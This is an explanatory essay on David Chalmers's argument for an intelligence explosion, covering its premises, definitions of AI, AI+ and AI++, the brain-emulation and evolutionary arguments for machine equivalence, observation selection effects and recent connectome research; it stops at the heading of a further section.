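# Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, its premises and its defeaters

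## The argument in four lines and the words it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. The best-known statement of the idea is in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning as an argument with three premises. The first is that machines will match human intelligence. The second is that those machines will lead to machines that exceed human intelligence, and the third is that these will lead to machines that exceed it about as far as people exceed mice. Philosophers, AI researchers and economists have since disputed the premises.

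Many writers call the same event "the singularity", a term the science fiction author Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. Chalmers found people using it in three ways. Some meant any accelerating technological change with unpredictable consequences, and some meant a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses it for Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite.

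### Good's passage and the gap in it

In the passage Chalmers quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better ones. Good writes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again. In an IBM lecture six years earlier, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good had already imagined putting a machine to work on designing a better one, and said the explosion would "clearly" occur.

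In both versions, Good uses an adverb in place of premises. His definition establishes only that the machine designs better than people do. Chalmers adds that if people built the machine, and it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. That yields one new generation. A long series requires that each new machine be enough better at design than its maker to repeat the feat, that the gains not dwindle away, and that machines able to build successors actually build them. The passage also gives no reason to expect the first ultraintelligent machine. Good may have been right about all of these points, but a reader who doubts the explosion cannot tell from his words which of them to dispute.

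Chalmers wanted to remove that difficulty by writing out premises and a conclusion, so that readers could see what an opponent has to deny and what else the opponent must then accept. He thought academics had mostly ignored the idea of an intelligence explosion, perhaps because it sounded so speculative, and that the discussion had gone on in internet forums, popular books and workshops. He did not claim that his argument was conclusive. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had printed his paper, published a symposium of 26 commentaries on it by philosophers, AI researchers and others. Chalmers answered them the same year in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he repeated that he wanted anyone who rejects the singularity to have to be clear about which premise they reject.

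### Three levels of intelligence and four lines

The argument needs three terms, which Chalmers defines by comparison with people:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

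Chalmers fixes the human standard at its current level, so smarter future generations would not raise it. He also counts people with computing implants in their brains as artificial systems.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is larger than the step from AI to AI+. A system reaches AI+ by moving from the middle of the range of human ability to the top, but to reach AI++ it must then cross a gap something like the one between a mouse and a genius. Calling a system AI or AI+ only requires ranking it against people, but calling it AI++ requires comparing the sizes of two gaps in intelligence. Chalmers first assumes that some measure gives every system an intelligence value, and later in the paper he tries to do without this assumption.

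Good's machine "far" surpasses everyone from the start, so it is above the threshold for AI+. For Chalmers, the process can begin with a machine that surpasses the best human by any margin. This smaller first step is easier to believe, but it means the later steps must produce a larger increase in intelligence.

His first formulation has two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He then splits the first of these in two and adds qualifications about time and about interference, which gives the argument its standard form:

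1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls line 1 the equivalence premise, line 2 the extension premise and line 3 the amplification premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. It can be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war, or something about what people and machines want.

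Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he also treats as "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so. He chose these periods to be conservative. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021 (an estimate he later dropped), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he did not need it.

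The conclusion follows from the premises. Without the qualifications, the argument has the form "A; if A then B; if B then C; therefore C", which is modus ponens used twice. Adding the qualifications keeps the argument valid if the conclusion includes those from every step. If "centuries" means three hundred years and "decades" means fifty, AI++ arrives within four hundred years, provided that no defeater intervenes at any of the three steps. A lasting ban after the arrival of AI would prevent AI++ even though all three premises were true.

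Because the argument is valid, its conclusion is true if all three premises are true. But even if each premise is likely, the probability that all three are true can be much lower. Suppose someone gives the equivalence premise a probability of 0.8, and gives each later premise 0.8 assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is all the support the argument gives this person for its conclusion.

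Different objections to the argument target different parts of it. Someone who believes that no machine could do what a brain does denies the equivalence premise. Someone who believes that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be can grant that premise and deny the extension premise. A third sceptic might accept AI+ but hold that each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, and so deny the amplification premise and the "proportionality thesis" behind it, Chalmers's assumption that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Someone who expects governments to stop the research need not deny any premise, because they are predicting a defeater, which Chalmers's conclusion allows for.

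### What does not follow from the four lines

The argument does not imply that superintelligence will arrive within the next few decades. This matters more in 2026 than it did in 2010, because the version of the idea now in circulation involves much faster progress. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a cluster of views common among people who work on AI and its safety. They expect that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that the feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task. Williams observes that each of these claims combines a view about direction with one about speed and scale. Chalmers shares the view about direction but commits himself to very little about speed. Evidence that superintelligence will not arrive by 2030 therefore does not count against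 his conclusion, and accepting all four lines does not by itself give a reader reason to expect it by then.

The conclusion does not mention an explosion either. Its claim, in line 4, is that AI++ will exist, which would be true even if AI++ came about in some way other than machines designing better machines. The recursive process is the reason for believing the amplification premise. An opponent who refuted that reason would still have to show that the premise is false.

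The argument also doesn't show whether AI++ would be good or bad for anyone. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His sentence about the last invention adds a condition that Chalmers's quotation omits, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The fuller text is reprinted by the blog flyingpenguin in *Good 1964*. Chalmers lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the dangers, but he discusses outcomes separately, after the argument. The philosopher John Danaher made a similar division in *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, where he separated an "Explosion thesis" from an "Unfriendliness thesis" and an "Inevitability thesis". The four lines bear directly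 on the Explosion thesis. They cannot establish inevitability, because they hold only if there are no defeaters.

### Behaviour, speed and what counts as intelligence

The four lines do not mention consciousness because Chalmers stipulates, for the purposes of the argument, that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, and not by what goes on inside a system. He understands behaviour as the physical outputs a system produces. Dispositions matter because a system can give one brilliant answer by luck without being intelligent, so the measure has to include how it would respond across many situations.

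The stipulation sets aside a well-known family of objections. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could reproduce human behaviour, or even emulate a human brain, and still have no mind, because it lacked understanding or some other inner feature. Chalmers thinks they are wrong and argues so elsewhere, but his argument here does not depend on that. If a machine produces the outputs of a superintelligence, he says, it will transform the world whether or not it is "truly conscious or intelligent". A follower of Searle can accept every line of the argument and still say that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what the machines will have. That objection does not affect whether such machines will arrive or what they could do.

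Chalmers has kept intelligence and consciousness apart in his later public remarks. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he put the chance of a conscious AI within ten years at above one in five, according to MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023). That figure is not evidence for or against any of the premises. In *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (June 2026), an episode of Chris Hayes's podcast *Why Is This Happening?*, he described intelligence as the capacity to do sophisticated things and consciousness as what it feels like from the inside. Most researchers think that current AI systems are not conscious. If they are right, he said, the world already contains something like the "philosophical zombies" of his early work, beings that behave as people do but have no experience.

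Chalmers also stipulates that speed and intelligence are independent, so a system that runs faster but changes in no other relevant way has not become more intelligent. An AI with the abilities of an average person is still AI, not AI+, even if new hardware runs it a thousand times faster. Without this stipulation, faster hardware would be the easiest way to satisfy the extension premise.

It also separates Good's explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 and Yudkowsky summarized in a few lines in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines take over the design. Their first doubling takes two years, but each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would pass every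 finite limit within that time. As Chalmers acknowledges, physics rules out infinite speed, though it may allow speeds far above those of the brain. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other. Chalmers still uses speed to support part of his argument, adding "soon after" to the amplification premise because he expects AI+ to run on hardware much faster than the brain.

The two stipulations conflict somewhat. If only outputs count, and one system produces in a day what takes another a decade, a test with a time limit will rank the faster system as more intelligent. To exclude speed, one has to judge what a system could produce given unlimited time. In the symposium, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter raised the difficulty of separating speed from intelligence, and Chalmers largely conceded it in the Reply. Chalmers had himself imagined a being that does in one second what the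 Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years, a speed-up of roughly 160 million times. He wrote that such a being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, if not mice. He suggested that one can distinguish improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms reasonably well, and then decide which to count as "intelligence". The choice affects how hard the premises are to defend, though it would make little difference to people living alongside such a being.

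### Chalmers's own forecasts, 2010 and 2026

Chalmers did not expect the first premise to come true soon. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, would surprise him. His credence that it would arrive before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". He distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from faster hardware because he thought the main obstacle was software, where no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

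By June 2026, Chalmers's expectations had changed considerably. He told Hayes that as a student he would have said human-level AI might take a hundred years, but progress over the last fifteen years had been much faster than he and many others expected, and people were now seriously asking whether it could happen in the next five. He thought AI systems were already at least as good as an average human at "all kinds of things", including mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy, though perhaps not yet as good as the very best humans. When asked about the outcome for humanity, he found it hard to be optimistic. He did not offer a new probability or a new date.

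These remarks, read with his definitions, come close to implying that AI has arrived and AI+ has not. Chalmers did not put it that way, and a system that is as good as the average person at many tasks may still be less intelligent overall. If AI has arrived, though, it took less than two decades of the centuries he allowed for it in the equivalence premise. He has also changed his account of the obstacle. He told Hayes that the neural networks that set off the current boom in 2012 had much the same basic architecture as older ones, and that the big difference was computing power. If so, hardware was a much larger part of the problem than he supposed in 2010, and the people who extrapolated from it had a better case than he acknowledged.

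## The first premise: machines can equal us because brains can be copied

Chalmers gave two arguments in 2010 for the equivalence premise, the claim that machines will match human intelligence. The first starts from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second is that the brain is a physical mechanism whose workings people will eventually be able to copy in a machine, and that the copy would be about as intelligent as the original. In the Reply, Chalmers relied mainly on the brain argument, which if sound is enough to support the premise, because the symposium had raised doubts about the evolutionary argument that he could not fully dispel.

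### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He took the term from a 2008 report on whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
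3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A "machine" here is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines in this sense, and Chalmers sees nothing in biology or physics that would make the brain an exception. A machine in this sense need not be a computer, so a person can agree that the brain is a machine but deny that it computes.

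Chalmers gives two reasons to think we will have the capacity to emulate the brain. The first is that simulation can approximate physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like, and simulating a machine's smallest processes closely enough is a way of emulating the machine. The second is that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines and shows no sign of reaching a limit.

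The point about small-scale physics shows at most that emulation is possible. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and nobody proposes to track them all. To emulate a brain within centuries, researchers would have to work at a much coarser level, such as cells and their connections, and only the record of progress suggests they will succeed. Much of the later disagreement is about how coarse a copy can be.

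The step from emulation to AI is nearly true by definition. An emulation of an average person would behave roughly as that person does, so on Chalmers's behavioural measure it would be about as intelligent. This step doesn't require a theory of intelligence. As Chalmers wrote in the Reply, brute-force emulation could come first, and researchers could then experiment on the emulation to work out how it thinks.

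### The classic objections

Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured by behaviour, so the objections of Searle and Block don't defeat his premise, because neither disputes an emulation's outputs. In 1980 Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. His replies look fluent, yet he understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. In 1981 Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a given length and looks up each reply. His example counts more against measuring intelligence by behaviour than against emulation, because a lookup table does none of the brain's internal processing, while an emulation simulates that processing by definition.

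The stipulation doesn't help against J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose or Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that people can do things computers cannot. Lucas relied on Gödel's theorem. Any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has a statement that it cannot prove but that a person reasoning about the system can apparently see to be true. A computer running a fixed program is such a system, so Lucas concluded in 1961 that the mind is more than any machine. Building on this reasoning, Penrose proposed that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist in applying explicit rules to symbols, which is how most AI programs of the time worked.

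The usual reply to Lucas is that a person can see only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Chalmers thinks all these objections fail, but his answer in the singularity paper does not depend on refuting them, because his argument does not require AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that relies on special quantum processes. Dreyfus can allow that it is a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as artificial neural networks do. In either case, engineers could in principle build artificial systems that use the same processes.

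This answer to Dreyfus has held up well, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. It also answers Penrose, but if he is right that the brain relies on processes no algorithm can reproduce, an ordinary computer cannot simulate the brain's physics as closely as one likes, and Chalmers loses one of his two supports for the claim about capacity. Engineers would first have to identify the quantum process and then build hardware that uses it, and the history of computing would be a poor guide to when they might succeed. Anyone who finds Penrose's physics credible therefore still has a reason to doubt the timing of AI, though not its possibility.

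Chalmers regards Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is nonphysical and moves the body, as perhaps the most important remaining objection. If this view is true, a copy of the brain alone would lack something that affects behaviour, so the objection applies even when intelligence is measured by behaviour. Many dualists hold a weaker view. Chalmers himself has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, and a dualist who thinks consciousness makes no difference to what the body does can accept the whole emulation argument. Dualism threatens the argument only if something nonphysical influences behaviour and can be neither emulated nor created artificially. Chalmers finds little evidence for such an influence but does not consider the question entirely settled. Neurons firing in ways their physical causes could not explain would be evidence for it, but neuroscience has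 not found any.

### Understanding, bodies and culture

The symposium's critics worried more about what a copied brain would leave out. Awret (2012), who edited the symposium, summarizes their positions in its *Introduction*. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that the brain is non-computational, that replacing neurons with artificial parts makes sense as a thought experiment but is meaningless in reality, and that consciousness is crucial for understanding and wisdom. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that the brain does not simply process symbols and is inseparable from its surroundings. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn held that information depends intrinsically on context, which complicates any attempt to define intelligence better. Chalmers thought Nunn's underlying worry was that AI would omit culture.

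Awret lists Greenfield as rejecting both the claim that the brain is a machine and the claim that we will be able to emulate it, and thinks Heylighen seems to reject both too. But even if the brain does not compute and works only inside a body, it can still consist of law-governed parts. These objections weaken the claim about emulation more, because they add to what someone would have to copy.

Chalmers replied that he never equated intelligence with information processing, and that if a critic substitutes "understanding" for "intelligence", the emulation argument still gives reason to expect machines with human-level understanding. This is a little too quick, because it depends on what understanding is. If understanding is a matter of behaviour, an emulation would have it by definition, since it is stipulated to behave like the brain it copies. If understanding is something inner, as Searle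 thought, that stipulation doesn't help, and Chalmers has to rely on a view he defends separately, that a system with the brain's internal computational structure would also have the inner aspects of a mind. That view may be right, but it is much more controversial than any of the four lines above.

Chalmers's answer about bodies and culture is stronger. Engineers can put an AI in a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they can simulate the physical and cultural environment along with the brain, which would take more computing. A copy of an adult's brain would also start out with what that adult had learned from having a body and growing up among people. According to Awret, Heylighen rejected the simulated version because he held that confining an AI to a virtual world would greatly diminish its abilities, and that nobody can successfully simulate senses that evolution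 honed over hundreds of millions of years. The objection to virtual worlds doesn't apply to a robot. Blind people and deaf people are no less intelligent than others, so an AI could presumably reach human level with senses worse than ours.

According to Chalmers, Heylighen also argued that a lack of values could make growth in intelligence level off, as a shortage of resources would, and so prevent an explosion. Chalmers replied that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, and that an AI could live in one.

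That shows that an AI could have values, but not that it could acquire them quickly, and the same goes for anything else it must learn from the world. Faster thinking doesn't speed up real feedback. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a one-day experiment as a wait of nearly three years. A simulated environment could run as fast as the emulation, but its builders can put into it only what they already believe, so it is a poor way to discover that they were wrong. Chalmers offers the robot and the simulation as alternatives, but they are not equally good for Heylighen's purposes. The difference hardly matters for the equivalence premise, because an AI could take twenty years to grow up, as people do, and still arrive well within the centuries the premise allows. It matters more for the later premises, where Chalmers counts on fast hardware to shorten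 each step.

### How much detail, and how many centuries

Greenfield also objected that neurons are plastic. They adapt to new situations, and a faithful copy would need the chemistry that lets them do so. Chalmers accepted that this means more work but called it a difference in degree, not in kind.

Awret reports that Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, went further and denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Plotnitsky also suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon, and that an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe. Chalmers replied that the copy need not be exact, and that the simulated components have to match the real ones only to within something like the brain's background noise. The emulation would then do things the person might well have done, even if not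 exactly what the person would have done. A copy that only has to be that accurate may not need to simulate the smallest scale, which makes Plotnitsky's point about microphysics less important. Chalmers's reply still leaves open which components are essential.

To allow for the uncertainty, Chalmers set out a rough timetable ending in about 2300. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 researchers would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He thought another century should be more than enough for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and he added a third for the body and its interactions with the environment. He called these figures "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and he was sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that emulation might be possible within decades.

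These figures are not based on a calculation, but they are persuasive because they are generous. To reject them, a critic has to name a feature of the brain that intelligence depends on and that scientists could not capture in a century or more. Plasticity and complexity are hard to capture, but it is difficult to see why they would take longer than that.

### What researchers have copied so far

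Brain emulation now has a stricter vocabulary than Chalmers used. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

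Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a working model. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the position in late 2025 roughly as follows:

| Animal | Wiring map | Activity recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*, about 300 neurons) | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons | Crawling and basic responses to the senses |
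| Fruit fly | Complete female brain; complete male central nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole-brain images; tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Some eye movements and responses to visual motion |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, 1% of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
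| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in clinical settings | Human-scale test runs with very simplified neurons |

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, after some fifteen years of work. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can move but does not yet learn or find its way towards a chemical, as real worms do. Part of the difficulty is that wiring alone does not determine how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took paths that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. Greenfield was right that a diagram of fixed parts leaves out a lot, but researchers discovered this by measuring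 what was missing, which is some evidence for Chalmers's view that the problem can be solved with more work.

The fly got the most attention in 2026. In March, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of all 139,255 neurons in a fly's brain driving a simulated body, according to *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a blog post by the company Nexithon Technologies. The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but the model has no rules for changing its own connections, so it cannot form memories. In September, the journal *Cell* published the male fly's complete central nervous system, and hobbyists soon had "fly brains" playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model had overlearned a single track of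 the game and made little use of its sensory input.

*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report in China Science Daily, describes a more careful model, a digital fruit fly that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented in November. His team linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to its motor neurons, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons made the walking model turn. This is better evidence than lifelike walking because it compares the model's neural activity with that of real flies.

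In August, *The digital sphinx* (2026) showed how little lifelike walking proves. Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's wiring to a fly's simulated body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, but it taught them nothing about either animal. A flexible enough trained component can produce the behaviour whatever the wiring behind it. Chalmers's standard is harder to meet this way, since it includes dispositions across many situations and not just one gait. But nobody has yet met it for a worm, let alone a person.

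The largest complete wiring map grew from about 300 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 139,255 in 2024, a factor of roughly 460 in 38 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 620,000 times as many as the fly's. If the same exponential rate continued, a complete human map would arrive a little after 2100, close to Chalmers's date for cells and connections. But this projection rests on only two data points, and the wiring is the easier part. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep researchers from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future, so modellers will have to infer what neurons do from how they look and connect, which no one yet knows how to do reliably. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble.

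Far more people have been working on machine learning than on emulation. In 2010 Chalmers listed both as possible routes to AI, along with artificial evolution and direct programming, and doubted only direct programming. The systems that changed his expectations by 2026 are trained neural networks. Their design is partly inspired by neurons, but nobody copied them from a brain, and they have more in common with the diary model than with an emulated person. That does not disqualify them if the measure is behaviour. If training produces AI, the equivalence premise is true even if Greenfield and Plotnitsky are right that brains are too hard to copy. If training stalled short of human level, emulation would matter again for this premise, because the brain would still be a working example of a machine that reaches that level.

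## The first premise: machines can equal us because evolution made us

Chalmers's other argument for the equivalence premise does not depend on copying a brain. Evolution has already produced human-level intelligence, and it did so without planning or understanding anything. People can plan and understand, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. Chalmers sets the argument out in three lines:

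1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made the same point in 1976 with a comparison to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and AI likewise need not arise through anything like natural selection.

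Chalmers considers several objections to the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural or other nonmechanical help, followed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To make these doubts easier to locate, he changes "produced human-level intelligence" in both premises to "produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously". The second premise then becomes easier to accept, because it concerns only an evolution that needed no special help. The first becomes harder to establish, because Chalmers takes "nonmiraculously" to exclude extraordinary luck as well. A biologist can be certain that natural selection produced the human brain without knowing how likely it was to do so.

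### Why our own existence is weak evidence

In the symposium, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) turned the worry about luck into the main objection to the argument. Any species intelligent enough to ask how it came about will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. This is true whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on almost none, because no one can ask the question on planets where it didn't evolve. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way we get the evidence guarantees what we will observe.

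Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, simple algorithms for intelligence are common, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to the human brain, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would see, as we do, that evolution had produced intelligence there. They would be wrong to conclude that intelligence evolves easily, and engineers who reran evolution to produce it would almost certainly fail.

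A second gap in the argument is that engineers might not be able to build intelligence even if evolution found it without much luck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the step from evolution to engineers needs its own evidence about what engineers can do. They add that someone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were too hard for evolution.

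### One planet in ten or one in a trillion

How much the selection effect matters depends on how people should reason from the fact that they are observers, which philosophers have not settled. Suppose, for example, that the universe contains 10¹⁵ planets with life, that all civilizations have the same number of members, and that someone starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely. On the first, intelligence is easy to evolve and arises on one in ten of these planets, which makes 10¹⁴ civilizations. On the second, it is hard to evolve and arises on one in a trillion, which makes 1,000.

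We could only have found ourselves on a planet with observers, so Earth is not a random draw from all planets with life. Naive reasoning treats it as one. The chance of finding intelligence on a randomly drawn planet with life is 1/10 if intelligence is easy to evolve and 1/10¹² if it is hard, so finding it on Earth would seem to favour "easy" by 100 billion to one.

The self-sampling assumption corrects this. Under it, people reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, every member of that group lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the observation is equally certain and the odds stay at one to one. This requires a universe large enough to contain somebody on either hypothesis. With only a billion living planets, the chance that any civilization existed would be about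 one in a thousand on the hard hypothesis, and the existence of one would be evidence against that hypothesis.

The self-indication assumption adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. A person who accepts it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in their situation. There are 10¹⁴ civilizations under "easy" and 1,000 under "hard", so the odds in favour of "easy" are multiplied by 100 billion. The naive reasoner reached the same answer with a different justification. Even someone who initially thought "hard" a million times more likely would now favour "easy" by 100,000 to one.

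Under the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary argument therefore holds up almost regardless of what biologists discover, which many people will find suspicious. Anyone who accepts the assumption must also become certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if they gave that any positive probability to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom also note that the assumption does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence arises quickly and everywhere, because few civilizations would then find themselves, as we do, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens. They do not choose between the assumptions. Chalmers wrote in the Reply that he was "fairly sympathetic" to self-indication, but he did not defend it against these difficulties.

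### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

People who accept only the self-sampling assumption can still learn from evolution if they look at things observers were not bound to find. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. Suppose it exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers like us, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Humans did not need bats to evolve, so finding bats on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

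The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Fairly complex learning evidently evolved from simple nervous systems several times, so this step did not need extraordinary luck.

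This leaves two points at which luck may have mattered. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step from octopus, crow or chimpanzee to human is hard, or the common ancestor already had an unusually extendible kind of brain. The last would be a selection effect shared by all these animals, and Shulman and Bostrom describe nervous systems as one of the features that evolved only once. No other species has independently reached human-level intelligence. That may be because the step is hard, or because the first species to take it occupies the niche and drives its rivals to extinction, as people seem to have done with the other hominids.

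The timing of our evolution is another kind of evidence, though the first conclusion people drew from it was unfavourable. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on a planet that will be habitable for perhaps 5.5 billion. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, we should expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically takes far longer than planets stay habitable, and that we are a rare exception.

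His model also limits the number of improbable steps. A step is "hard" if evolution would on average need longer than the planet's habitable period to complete it. The chance of completing *n* such steps in sequence within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t* to the power *n*, so among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. If 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remain, *t*/*T* is 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With seven, 0.8⁷ or 21% would have, the figure the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With a hundred, about one in five billion would have. A long series of improbable steps is therefore very unlikely, and Carter ended up with one or two, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024).

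The estimated number of hard steps depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. On average, the last of *n* hard steps leaves a fraction 1/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period unused. If 1.1 billion years remain out of 5.5 billion, that suggests four steps, but if 2.2 billion remain out of 6.6 billion, it suggests two. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues for a longer future, and so for fewer steps, but adds that intelligence could be extremely rare even with one. The timing of the steps cannot show how hard each one was. Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick five locks, and we hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. In successful attempts, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick takes about as long as one that would normally take ten hours.

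A probability of one in a trillion is therefore still possible if one or two steps account for nearly all of the improbability. Whether this matters for AI depends on which steps they are. If the hard step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can skip it, because computers run on electricity and do not need a metabolism. If it was the evolution of neurons, or something in the transition from ape to human, engineers may face the same difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. On the self-sampling assumption, they find the evidence still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, though it rules out many particular ways in which it could be. Their conclusion is more guarded than Awret's summary of it, which says that human-level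 intelligence is not exceedingly improbable on a planet like Earth.

### The cost of repeating evolution

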